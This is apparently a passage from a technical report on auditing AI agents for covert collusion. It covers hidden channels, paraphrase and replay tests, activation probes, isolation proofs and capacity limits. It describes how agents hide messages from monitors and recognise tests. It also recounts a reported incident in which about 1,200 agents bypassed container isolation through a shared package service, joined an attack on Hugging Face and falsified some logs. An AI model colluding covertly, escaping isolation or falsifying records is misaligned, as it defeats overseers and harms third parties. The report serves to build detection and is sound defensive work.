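These limits all concern a passive monitor, which reads messages and passes them on unchanged. An active monitor could reword each message before delivering it. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that this can be very effective when the agents have no secret key, for example because they are still establishing one. The number of errors the monitor must introduce to destroy the hidden channel grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. A text 10,000 times as long would need at most about 100 times as many errors, so spreading a hidden message over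 a longer text makes it easier to destroy.

Agents that already share a key are harder to disrupt. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive a warden who can make only limited changes to the text, and Anwar and colleagues cite methods that withstand paraphrasing. Rewording may also remove details that honest agents need.

Paraphrasing is not a reliable test for hidden content either. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic has paraphrased a model's written reasoning, trained one copy of an earlier version of the model on the originals and another on the paraphrases, and compared their performance. If the copy trained on the originals does better, paraphrasing may have removed something useful, but that could have been an ordinary step in the reasoning. If the two copies perform equally well, there may still be hidden content that survived the paraphrasing or that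 neither copy learned to read.

The auditor can also look at what the agents do, because undetectable messages can still lead to visibly matching bids, as in the earlier example where K was a secret coin flip. Anwar and colleagues propose giving the same message to the receiver and to a trusted model that doesn't have the code, then comparing how they act.

Finally, some agents may not need text to communicate. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) studies agents that pass each other numbers from inside their networks instead of words. An auditor who has only the transcript sees the action that follows but not what the first agent passed to the second.

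## Re-running agents and reading their internal states

An auditor can re-run a software agent's decision, which a competition authority cannot do with managers who set a price. If the firm has logged everything the agent read before it bid, the auditor can restore that input and sample new bids as often as the budget allows. The auditor can also change one part of the input and leave the rest alone. Most of the limits described so far apply to auditors who only have a record of what happened, and re-running avoids several of them.

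### Repeating one day

In an ordinary record, waiting for contexts to repeat can take years. Re-running can supply the repeats in minutes.

In the earlier example of linked agents, B copies or reverses A's bid depending on a secret function h of the context. The auditor restores one day and has both agents bid ten times. The context is the same each time, so h is too, and the bids either match in all ten runs or differ in all ten. Two honest agents tossing separate fair coins would produce such a pattern with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. An auditor who doesn't know how often honest agents would bid high can instead shuffle A's bids among the runs. If each agent bids high in five of the ten runs, only 2 of the 252 possible arrangements match or oppose B's bids perfectly, so a random shuffle would produce the pattern with probability of about 0.008.

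The runs also do not influence one another, because each starts from the same restored state. So one hundred re-runs of a cold weekday could support the earlier certificate for that context, at an epsilon of 0.2, without the assumption that real days are independent.

This works only if the auditor runs the agents together, with everything that originally connected them still in place. Restoring them on separate machines may cut the hidden link, and the new bids would then be independent.

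The bids also have to vary between runs, which they normally won't at a temperature of zero. A pair of agents whose bids never change passes any test of independence. Agents with a shared list of coin flips in their memories pass for the same reason. Restoring the day also restores that day's entry on the list, so the auditor unknowingly conditions on the secret, and both agents bid high in all ten runs.

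### Changing what one agent knows

To test directly whether A influences B, the auditor can restore a day, toss a coin, and set A's private cost to high or low according to the result, leaving everything else unchanged. If B bids high more often after heads than after tails, something must have carried information from A to B.

The auditor doesn't need to model the context for this, because the coin toss is unrelated to the gas price, the weather forecast and anything else the auditor may have overlooked. The conditional randomisation test required the auditor to know how A's bids are distributed, whereas here the auditor chooses the distribution of A's input. Scrambling the message with the secret bit K, as in the earlier example, doesn't help the agents either, because B could unscramble it and its bid would follow the coin.

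The number of runs depends on how small an influence the auditor wants to find. For a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the number needed after each result of the coin toss is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the rate at which B bids high and d is the change in that rate. For a change of 10 percentage points near 50 percent, n is about 392, or 784 runs in total. A change of one point would take 100 times as many. If the auditor makes the 784 runs and B bids high equally often in both groups, the 95 percent confidence interval for the influence extends about 7 points in each direction. That is already a certificate of a kind, though only for the average influence over the contexts in the test.

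An average over runs can hide B's dependence on A. Suppose B either copies A's cost or does the opposite, depending on the last digit of the gas price. Over a mixture of days the two effects cancel, as they did in the covariance tests, and no number of runs will show a difference in the average. The auditor therefore has to compare runs within the same context.

Four runs per context are enough to prevent the cancelling. The auditor runs each context twice with a high cost and twice with a low one, then pairs each high-cost run with a low-cost run. For each pair, the auditor subtracts B's bid in the low-cost run from its bid in the high-cost run, counting a high bid as 1 and a low bid as 0. The product of the two differences averages to the square of A's influence in that context. This product is always 1 for the agents that switch on the last digit, because their differences are both 1 or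 both −1, and it averages zero for an honest B.

This is the same idea as the four-day test of Canonne and colleagues, but the auditor no longer has to wait for a context to occur four times, so the number of runs does not depend on the number of possible contexts. With 400 randomly drawn contexts and 1,600 runs, the average product has a standard error of about 0.025 if B tosses a fair coin. If the average is zero, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the average squared influence is below about 0.04. This bound still allows an influence of 20 points in every context, or complete control of B's bid in 4 percent of them.

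### Rare triggers

Agents could use that 4 percent by coordinating only when the forecast is extreme, or only when a certain phrase appears in the auction notice. Suppose the auditor draws m contexts at random from real auctions, tests each one, and finds nothing. If the agents coordinate in a share f of contexts, and the test always detects it, the probability of m clean results is (1 − f)^m. This falls to 5 percent when f is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the auditor can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the agents coordinate in at most about 3/m of contexts.

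Three hundred clean contexts thus limit coordination to about 1 percent of days. Ruling out agents that coordinate on one day a year would take about 1,100 contexts, and ruling out a trigger that occurs once in a million contexts would take three million. Because the limit applies to the share of days, not money, an operator who buys much more power on extreme days could have the auditor draw contexts in proportion to the power bought. That would limit the affected share of purchases instead.

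If the test detects coordination in only 80 percent of affected contexts, the limit weakens from 3/m to 3.75/m. Testing for an influence of 10 percentage points in each of 300 contexts, at 784 runs each, takes about 235,000 runs. At the 5 percent level, the test would flag about 15 of those contexts even if the agents were honest. The auditor can re-run the flagged contexts, which is impossible with a flagged day in an ordinary record.

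### Rewording a message

So far, any influence of A on B has counted as evidence of a hidden link. But when agents are allowed to talk to each other, B can have good reasons to respond to A. For example, if A writes that a shared power line is down, B should take that into account. The auditor needs to distinguish responses to a message's open meaning from responses to something hidden in it.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) proposes doing this by rewording the message. A faithful paraphrase should not change what B does if B is reading the message only for its meaning, but it will probably destroy any code in the wording. Some agents may be sensitive to wording for innocent reasons, so the test, called PoPLi, also puts an outsider in B's place. The outsider is a fresh copy of B's model with the same role and public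 history, but without B's private instructions, memory or notes.

For each logged decision, the auditor samples five replies to the original message and five to the paraphrase, sorts them into lowering, holding, raising or withdrawing the price, and measures the total variation distance between the two sets. Even two sets of five replies to the same message can differ by chance, by 0.25 on average if the listener chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. To correct for this, the auditor samples five more replies to the original message, measures their distance from the first five, and subtracts it from the distance between original and paraphrase. PoPLi is the partner's result minus the outsider's.

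Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. In some markets, two sellers, A and B, shared a private code. If A's message began with S, B was to hold its price, and if it began with L, B was to lower it. A script wrote A's messages so that their first letters had nothing to do with their meaning. Each of the five conditions had ten markets and 40 replayed decisions. The fifth has two rows because A's stated intention sometimes agreed with the code and sometimes contradicted it. The last column shows how many markets a language model flagged as collusive after reading every seller's messages.

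| Condition | PoPLi | 95 percent interval | Markets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, A openly states its intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention, in agreement | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
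| Code and stated intention, in conflict | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

PoPLi separated the markets with a code from those without one. The message monitor did not, and it flagged the fewest markets in the condition where the pair relied on the code alone. When it read only A's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets. The message monitor's nine alarms in the markets without collusion may not all be mistakes, because the other sellers had openly discussed price floors without being told to, but it never identified A and B as a pair.

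The result covers an easy case. The experimenter supplied the code, a single letter carried it, and any paraphrase was likely to change that letter. In all 40 decisions sampled from the first coded markets, B had also written about the code in its private notes. An auditor who can replay B's full input can also read those notes, so they would have found this code without statistics.

The test misses codes carried by the choice of topic. If A mentions repairs on days when it will bid high and the weather on other days, a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic, so B's behaviour doesn't change. The test also misses signals sent earlier, because it edits only the latest message. And it can't detect collusion when agents coordinate through a shared reward and exchange only neutral messages, as in the second row of the table.

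The outsider would share any convention stored in the model's weights. Both copies would then react to the rewording, and the difference between their reactions would shrink towards zero. The auditor should therefore look at the outsider's own reaction as well as the difference. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from another developer. If the difference grows when the outsider has different weights, the convention is probably stored in the original model's weights.

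### Reading activations

An agent's internal state may differ when it colludes, even if its words and bids look ordinary. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test whether probes can detect collusion in situations they were not trained on.

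The training runs are committee meetings in which four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver, and then vote. The runs cover 50 scenarios. In half of the runs, two of the agents first meet in a private channel, under instructions to steer the vote. Rose and colleagues discarded collusive runs in which the pair did not clearly follow the plan, then trained a probe to score how much each agent's activations resemble a colluder's. They compared five ways of judging the whole group, such as taking the highest score or subtracting the two lowest scores from the two highest.

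They then applied the detectors, without retraining, to two other kinds of task. The first covers six settings, including code review and stock recommendations. In the second, two blackjack players secretly count cards, and one tells the other the count through casual table talk, using a code the pair has just invented.

Such detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen collusive run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the committee setting, the best method scored 1.00 on all four models. The table shows the range from the worst to the best method on the new tasks.

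| Model | Six new settings | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The blackjack result is impressive because the collusion was hard to spot in the messages. Claude Sonnet 5 read them after being given examples from the committee meetings and caught 11 of 20 collusive games. It caught all 20 without a false alarm only after seeing examples of card-counting codes.

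But an auditor has to choose a method before knowing which one will work. Comparing how similar the agents' activations are was the best method for GPT-OSS 20B in both columns, but for Qwen3-32B it was no better than guessing in the six new settings. Rose and colleagues expected something like this, since they know of no single test that is best against every possible group of colluders.

AUROC is also a poor measure of how a detector performs when false accusations must be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38 percent of the collusive runs in the six new settings. An auditor who certified every run the detector didn't flag would certify the other 62 percent. The 1 percent rate is itself uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs. By the 3/m rule, no false alarms in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 8 percent.

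A more basic worry is that the probes may have learned to detect whether an agent has read instructions to collude, rather than whether it is colluding. Rose and colleagues tried several ways to prevent this, but their detectors did much less well when nobody had given such instructions. In one environment, pairs of agents approved each other's work even though a software bug prevented them from checking it properly. The best method scored 0.73, and three of the five scored close to 0.5. The agents may not have been deliberately colluding, so some of the poor performance may be because the labels were wrong.

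### Shared information inside the agents

An auditor can also look for dependence between activations without training a probe on examples of collusion. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, estimate the mutual information between the internal states of every pair of agents. They treat the results as a network in which stronger dependence means a stronger connection, and then look for the division into two groups that cuts the least. More precisely, they approximately minimise

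cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B),

where A and B are now groups of agents, the cut is the total strength of the connections between the groups, and the volume of a group is the total strength of all its members' connections. Dividing by volume discourages the method from simply splitting off one weakly connected agent. The auditor can divide each group again to find smaller ones.

In one experiment, 12 small networks earned rewards for matching the actions of others in their group of four. The method's first division of the networks kept the three groups intact in four of five trials. In a control experiment, Berg and colleagues trained 12 agents separately, with those in each group imitating the same fixed rule, and agents in the same group then agreed 98 percent of the time. The method correctly found no groups when each agent received its own random input during the measurement,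 but it found clear groups when all the agents received the same input, even though the agents had no connection to one another.

This is the same problem of an overlooked common input, now inside the agents. It also affects the successful experiment, because the networks in each group received the same target as part of their input. The method may have detected that shared information rather than any coupling learned through the reward. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information cannot distinguish direct influence from common inputs. An auditor who can re-run the agents could give them separate random inputs, but would then be relying on that intervention to rule out the innocent explanation.

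The paper's tests on a language model resemble the auction less closely. They use a single small model reading sentences about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treat the activations at each name as if they belonged to a separate agent. The method recovered the teams described in the text, but when the stated team labels contradicted who was working with whom, it grouped the names by label. Because it measures dependence between pairs, it can miss three agents whose bids are related only through an xor pattern.

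Interventions are also central to monitoring agents that exchange activations directly. *Beyond the Transcript* compares each exchange with a matched run in which the monitor blocks the private signal or replaces it with an ordinary one. If the receiver's bids change, the signal influenced them. The full monitor, which also checks whether the signal looks unusual, reached an average AUROC of 0.993 when both agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones.

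In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, comparing matched runs separated all the collusive exchanges from the others, while the check for unusual signals scored only 0.50 to 0.67. This supports intervening rather than just watching, though each result comes from at most 12 groups of exchanges. The attack was also a convenient one to detect, because the experimenters used one fixed signal, optimised in advance, and told the receiver to expect it. The AUROC figures above also count detecting collusion through ordinary text as a success for the monitor, so they do not measure detection of hidden signals alone.

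### Comparing messages with actions

Activations and messages may show a plan that the agents never carry out. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures words and actions separately. Its agents share a cooperative task, such as assigning software jobs or moving hospital patients, and the auditor can calculate how much each possible choice would have earned. An agent's regret is the reward it missed by not making its best choice, given what the others did. If two agents' average regret falls relative to everyone else's, their actions have favoured the pair. A language model also rates the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

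This gives three kinds of case. Direct collusion shows in both the agents' messages and their actions, while hidden collusion shows only in their actions. In attempted collusion, the agents discuss a plan to collude but do not gain from it.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel and comparing the results with runs in which everyone used the public one. When they told the pair to maximise its own reward, the pair's advantage rose in 15 models, and the rating of its messages rose by at least a point in 15. Without that instruction, the advantage rose in 11 models, but the rating rose that much in only two.

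The count of 11 is weak evidence that many models collude quietly as soon as they get a private channel. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move either way, at least 11 of 19 would rise about a third of the time. A count of 15 or more would have been stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance only 1 percent of the time. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of secrecy.

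The disagreement between the two measures is still useful. Across models, the pair's advantage correlated slightly negatively with the rating of its messages, both with the instruction (−0.14) and without it (−0.24). An auditor who used the messages to choose which actions to examine would often choose the wrong ones. However, the method requires a known objective and a known pair of suspects. The grid operator's auditor has both, but an auditor of a large open market may not.

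### Memory, recognition and prior agreement

All of these re-runs depend on the auditor restoring everything the agent was using. An agent may keep notes in a file or fetch information from an outside service, and a log of its prompts may not include either. In PoPLi, the partner and the outsider differ only in the private material the auditor restores to one and withholds from the other. If the log had left out B's instructions and notes, the auditor would have compared two outsiders and found no difference.

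The auditor can check for missing material by replaying a decision unchanged and comparing the result with the logged one. In Denamganaï's markets, the original action was the most common reply in 84 percent of the earlier replays and 92 percent of the later ones. This level of agreement is enough to find a code the partner uses constantly, but it would not reveal a missing file that matters on one day in a hundred.

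An agent may also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. If B does this in half of the re-runs, the auditor will measure an influence of 20 points as 10, and if B does it every time, as zero. Unchanged replays are fairly safe, because a model that sees exactly the same text cannot tell that it is in a replay unless it can check a clock, a network connection or some other outside source. Changed inputs are more likely to reveal the test, especially if the new cost is inconsistent with the rest of the data.

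When Rose and colleagues told agents that they were being evaluated, the agents colluded anyway, and the score of one of the better methods fell only from 0.89 to 0.82. Rose and colleagues also cite later work by Das and colleagues in which agents learned of the monitoring. Probes still ranked the colluding agents well, but at a fixed threshold, which a certificate depends on, they sometimes caught far fewer of them.

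The auditor could randomise firm A's cost during real auctions, so that the agents would have no separate test to recognise. But firm A would then sometimes bid based on false information, and 784 auctions, held once a day, would take more than two years.

An auditor can re-run the agents perfectly and still miss a prior agreement. If both agents have agreed to bid high whenever the demand forecast passes a threshold, changing A's private cost or rewording its messages won't change B's bid. The auditor could replace B with a fresh copy that lacks B's private memory and see whether it bids differently. But the outsider in Denamganaï's markets usually set higher prices than B for reasons unrelated to the code, so a difference in price would not prove an agreement. The auditor could also replace A with an agent that always undercuts, and see whether B abandons the high price. A colluding B might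 do so to punish A, but an honest B would probably also cut its price to avoid losing the sale.

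## Preventing contact instead of detecting it

Re-running agents tests them on only a sample of inputs, so it will usually miss a trigger that occurs once in a million contexts. The grid operator could instead require both firms to run their agents on computers that it controls, built so that no information from agent A can reach agent B. If someone proves this from the design, the proof covers every input, including rare triggers. It also holds however well A can disguise a message, because no message can reach B. Such a proof is stronger than any statistical certificate, but it applies only to the design, and someone still has to establish that the real machines match it.

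### A bill that carries secrets

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program owned by someone else, called the service, and wants to be sure that none of the data gets back to the owner. The customer may be able to tell from wrong outputs that the service works badly, but a leak generally leaves no evidence.

Blocking files and messages does not stop every leak, because the service's owner has to receive a copy of the bill. If the service can choose the cents freely, its choice among 100 amounts can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of the customer's data. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce such a leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The service could also leak data by varying its load on the computer, which another program could notice as a change in speed. Unless the effect on speed is exactly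 zero, a suitable code will get data through reliably, though slowly if the effect is small.

Lampson's strictest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program cannot call any other program. He considered this impractical. His alternative, masking, lets the customer determine what the service puts into each channel. For example, the customer can calculate the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. The operating system would have to control the program's effect on the computer's speed, perhaps by slowing the program down. But masking every channel requires a complete list of channels, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously compile one for even a moderately complex system.

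In the auction, A's bid corresponds to the bill. The operator can't mask it, because A would then no longer be choosing its own bid. It can hide the bid from B until the auction closes, and it can restrict the bid's form. A price in whole cents between 0 and 100 euros can carry 13.3 bits, while a choice between high and low carries at most one, which B still receives when the operator publishes the bids.

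### Proving that nothing passes

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, stated precisely what it means for one group of users to have no effect on another. Take any sequence w of commands from all the users, delete every command from A, and compare what B sees. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible w,

what B sees after w = what B sees after w without A's commands.

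In one of their examples, A can create a file, F, and B can ask whether it exists. On an ordinary shared computer, B learns that F exists if A has created it, and that it doesn't if A hasn't. Because the answers differ, A interferes with B, and could send it one bit a day by creating the file or not. To satisfy the condition, the computer must report to B that F doesn't exist, whatever A has done. Stopping B from opening F would not be enough if the refusal revealed that F existed.

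In *Proof of Separability*, Rushby (1982) expressed a similar idea, that each user of a shared computer should see exactly what they would see on a separate machine of their own.

When agents behave randomly, the condition is that B's chance of each output is the same whatever A's input is. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a condition of this kind for a programming language designed for AI agents. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that calls the language model, so the guarantee applies to every agent written in the language. The guarantee is "termination-insensitive", meaning it does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes.

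Every such proof leaves some things out. Goguen and Meseguer stress that one must verify the code as well as the design, and they exclude anything users learn outside the system. Proofs about real computers commonly assume the hardware works correctly and ignore its exact timing, so they may not cover Lampson's leak through the computer's speed.

### Why a log cannot show it

Even a complete and accurate log of the agents' actions would not establish noninterference, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what would have happened in other possible runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes such requirements, which it calls hyperproperties, from rules that apply to each run separately, such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file". One log can show that a run broke a rule of the second kind.

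They give the example of a system that holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the secret. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system follows the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second system always outputs the secret, which breaks the rule. Every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, so no single log can show that a system breaks the rule. For the same reason, a software update that only removes possible behaviours can invalidate a proof that the system follows the rule.

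The rule in this example is too weak for an auditor of coordination. If the first system picks each of its three options equally often, its output equals the secret two-thirds of the time, and two agents could use that output to coordinate. The auditor therefore needs the version of noninterference that covers probabilities.

In a deterministic system, two runs are enough to prove that A interferes with B if B's inputs are the same in both, A's inputs differ, and B sees different results. Proving no interference would take a run for every possible input. The earlier test that set A's private cost by a coin toss makes the same kind of comparison, but it needs many runs because a randomised agent's bids also differ by chance.

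Noninterference can sometimes be proved without running the program. A method called self-composition joins two copies of a program, gives them the same public inputs but different secrets, and requires a proof that their public outputs always agree. Each run of the combined program contains a pair of runs of the original, so Clarkson and Schneider can use ordinary methods for proving properties of single runs. This is easier for a short program than for a language model. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that trained agents generally have no complete specification, which makes exhaustive certification difficult in practice. It is more realistic to prove properties of the barriers that isolate the agents.

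### Messages with only one permitted form

Agents that have to interact can't be completely isolated from each other. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) therefore aims for a weaker guarantee. Players of a game always pass some information just by playing, and the method of communication should not let them pass any more. The benchmark is a game in which the players sit in separate Faraday cages, which block outside signals, and a trusted dealer communicates privately with each of them. A protocol is collusion-free if players who cheat while using it can achieve nothing that they couldn't achieve from the cages.

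One of their games shows the difference. Player 1 privately sees three cards, each red or black with equal probability. Players 1, 2 and 3 then publicly guess the colours of the first, second and third cards in turn. If player 1 can secretly send player 2 one bit, players 1 and 2 can both be right every time. When the players are in the cages, player 2 learns only player 1's public guess. If player 1 always guesses correctly, that guess reveals nothing about the second card, and player 2 is right half the time. No plan lets both be right in more than half of the games, because whenever both are right, player 2 has guessed the second card's colour from the first card's colour, which is unrelated to it.

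Secure cryptographic protocols need randomness, which can carry hidden messages that no monitor can detect. Lepinski and colleagues solve this by confining the randomness to a stage before the cards are dealt, when the players have nothing to tell one another that they couldn't have discussed in advance. After that, all communication is public. Players still choose their moves, but the honest players accept only one message for each possible move, so a cheat can't hide information in how a move is announced. The player must prove that the message is the right one without revealing any secrets, and the honest players stop the game if the proof fails.

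The theorem also requires the players to exchange physical sealed envelopes before play begins, so that each has a secret key its partners cannot know. Lepinski and colleagues prove that public messages alone would not be enough for every game. They also assume that the players have no other channel while the protocol runs, so the guarantee does not cover players who signal by coughing or by timing their messages. At least one player must be honest, so if both suppliers in the auction were colluding, the operator would have to take part itself.

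The game must also be finite, and every move must be public. Poker qualifies if each player's choice of which cards to exchange is public. If the other players see only how many cards a player exchanges, no collusion-free protocol exists.

The grid operator could use such a protocol to remove hidden messages from the mechanics of an auction with a fixed number of rounds. It would not work for free-text discussions of repairs between agents A and B, because the same message can be worded in many ways and the choice of wording can hide information. It also would not stop them from using one day's published bid as a signal for the next day, because the auction's rules allow that.

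### Twelve hundred isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI, each run had its own isolated container. But in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

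The agents' containers were separate, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, nobody had explicitly designed this service to keep its users apart. In Lampson's terms, it was a storage channel, a place where one program can write and another can read. Lampson thought such channels were fairly easy to block once identified, and that the main difficulty was finding them all.

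Identifying this channel did not stop agents from communicating through the service. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another notes there since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the compromised installation offline and restricted what agents could do with the service. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the next day agents found a new way to use the service as a message board. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

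A spot check could easily have missed the contact. If there were 40,000 agents, the board's users made up 3 percent of them. An auditor who read the complete logs of 20 agents chosen at random would then have had a 54 percent chance of finding none of the board's users.

The logs were not entirely trustworthy either. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, though every case they found was a small-scale test. Some agents also communicated by other routes, which the investigators believe carried a small minority of the messages. But the investigators depended on data from OpenAI, which had selected most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the main board, so they could have missed agents that never used it. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.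 The figure of 1,200 is therefore approximate and counts only the users of one board, but even a much lower figure would show that the isolation had failed.

An operator that relies on isolation therefore has to keep testing it, ideally by having people try to pass messages between the agents' machines. These tests find routes that anyone can use, but they are less suited to detecting a private channel the agents already have. Schroeder de Witt notes that if agents can authenticate their messages to one another, an overseer can no longer pose as a partner to see whether they respond.

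### When one bit is enough

When closing a channel would take too many resources, Lampson suggested limiting its capacity, the number of bits it can reliably carry. The customer then knows the maximum amount of data that can escape. Schroeder de Witt accepts such limits but argues that they don't necessarily limit the harm.

Unlike an ordinary program, a strategic agent can choose to leak the most damaging yes-or-no fact in a customer's record, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If its partner can work out independently which fact that is, the channel only has to carry the answer, and one bit can be enough for the two agents to settle on a damaging joint action. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to Robert Aumann's 1974 work on correlated equilibria, in which a mediator coordinates players by giving each a little private advice.

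Suppose that on one day a year, a fault that only firm A knows about leaves the grid desperately short of reserve power, and a high price that day costs the operator a fortune. The two agents compete honestly on every other day. All B needs to know is whether today is the day. The average information in a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

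For p = 1/365, this is about 0.027 bits a day, or ten bits a year. Even if an auditor proved that a hidden channel carries at most 0.1 bits a day, that limit would still allow the agents several times the capacity they need.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leaked bits supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge that would make a harmful fact stand out to both of them.
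- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

It would be hard to show that two capable language models are not strategic, or that they have too little in common to settle on the same fact. Schroeder de Witt cites research in which models converged on the same conventions without communicating.

The condition on capacity is easier to check, but it is too weak as stated. Suppose the harmful fact is a fair coin flip, which has an entropy of one bit, and the channel gives B the wrong answer 11 percent of the time. Its capacity is 1 − H(0.11), or about half a bit. That meets the condition, but B is right 89 percent of the time. To limit B's accuracy to 56 percent, the auditor would have to reduce the capacity to about 0.01 bits. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt writes that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact,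 which fits these numbers better.

Capacity limits work much better when the harm is spread over many facts. Suppose B would profit slightly from knowing each of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts about A's customers, each equally likely to be true or false, and the hidden channel carries ten bits in total. B would get 500 right on average by guessing. The channel supplies only 0.01 bits per fact, so the average cannot rise above about 559, however the agents use it. If B instead needed a random 128-bit password, ten bits would raise its chance of guessing correctly from 2⁻¹²⁸ to at most 2⁻¹¹⁸, which is still negligible. Schroeder de Witt agrees that the older reasoning holds in such cases.

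He also acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow already measure leaks by their value to an attacker. But in their models the analyst specifies in advance what the attacker wants, and agents may choose a target the analyst hasn't considered. An operator who can't anticipate every target can limit the damage directly. In the auction, a price cap would limit the operator's loss on the day of the fault, whatever A had told B.

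### What isolation leaves in place

Isolated agents can still follow a rule they agreed on beforehand. Lepinski and colleagues acknowledge this, since no protocol controls what the players discuss before the game. Isolated agents can also coordinate using a secret list of coin flips if each brings a copy.

The operator can remove some of this by applying another of Lampson's rules, that a confined program must keep nothing from one use to the next. It could restart each agent every morning from a fixed copy, without private notes, which would delete a list stored in a file. But a convention the agents learned in training would remain in the models. Two copies of a model that follow the same rule also satisfy noninterference, because nothing that happens to A changes what B does.

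Training may have helped the agents in the July incident get around their isolation. OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the activity was trained while agents were using the earlier, unintended message board, but it does not establish that the model learned to get around isolation during that training. If it did, fresh containers would not have removed what it learned.

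## What an audit report can truthfully state

The grid operator asked for a certificate that agents A and B do not coordinate. After analysing the bids, re-running the agents and inspecting their isolation, the auditor must decide how much of that claim it can certify. The table ranks five statements it could make by strength.

| Statement | Evidence that would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
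| The agents do not coordinate | Proof that no information passes between them, and a full account of why each behaves as it does, including its training | Nothing, but nobody can yet supply this evidence for a trained language model |
| Their actions are conditionally independent, given this context | A design in which the agents share no input outside the context and randomise separately | Rules agreed beforehand, and whether the real machines match the design |
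| Dependence is below epsilon for contexts drawn from this population, under these assumptions | Enough repeated contexts, or a defensible assumption about how agents respond to the context | Agreed rules, smaller dependence, rare contexts and other populations |
| B's action changed by less than delta when the auditor randomised A's private input | Re-runs with every original connection in place | Shared secrets, agreed rules, and B's influence on A |
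| This test found nothing | The test result | Everything the test had little power to detect |

A record of bids cannot show that agents are not secretly coordinating, because innocent and colluding agents can leave identical records. Bid data also cannot establish that the bids are exactly independent conditional on Z, the information the auditor controls for. The system's design can guarantee this independence if each agent runs on its own isolated machine, receives only information included in Z, and draws its own random numbers. The auditor then has to check that the machines meet these conditions.

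The ranking is not strict, because a limit on dependence can hold when a limit on B's response to A fails, and vice versa. Agents that use a shared list of coin flips make dependent bids even though B does not respond to A's private cost. If A instead tells B its cost and then bids at random, B's bid can follow A's cost while the two bids stay independent. An auditor who can support both statements should report both. If the auditor can support only one, the statement based on the randomised test is more likely to be true because that test needs fewer assumptions.

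A weak test can find nothing even when agents are coordinating. The ten-day test described near the start misses the coordination between the pair 85 times in 100.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a pair coordinates, given that it passed:

P(coordination | pass) = c × (1 − power) / [c × (1 − power) + (1 − c) × (1 − level)],

where c is the chance of coordination before the test. Suppose c is 1 percent, the level is 5 percent and the power is 60 percent. Of 10,000 pairs, 100 coordinate and 40 of those pass. Of the 9,900 honest pairs, 9,405 pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance of coordination from 1 percent to 40/9,445, or 0.42 percent. The test also flags 60 coordinating pairs and 495 honest ones, so only about 11 percent of the pairs it flags are coordinating.

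If the test's power is 5 percent, the same as its level, then 95 coordinating pairs pass along with the 9,405 honest ones, and the chance that a passing pair is coordinating stays at 1 percent. By Shah and Peters's theorem, an auditor can do no better than this when the context is continuous and the auditor makes no further assumptions.

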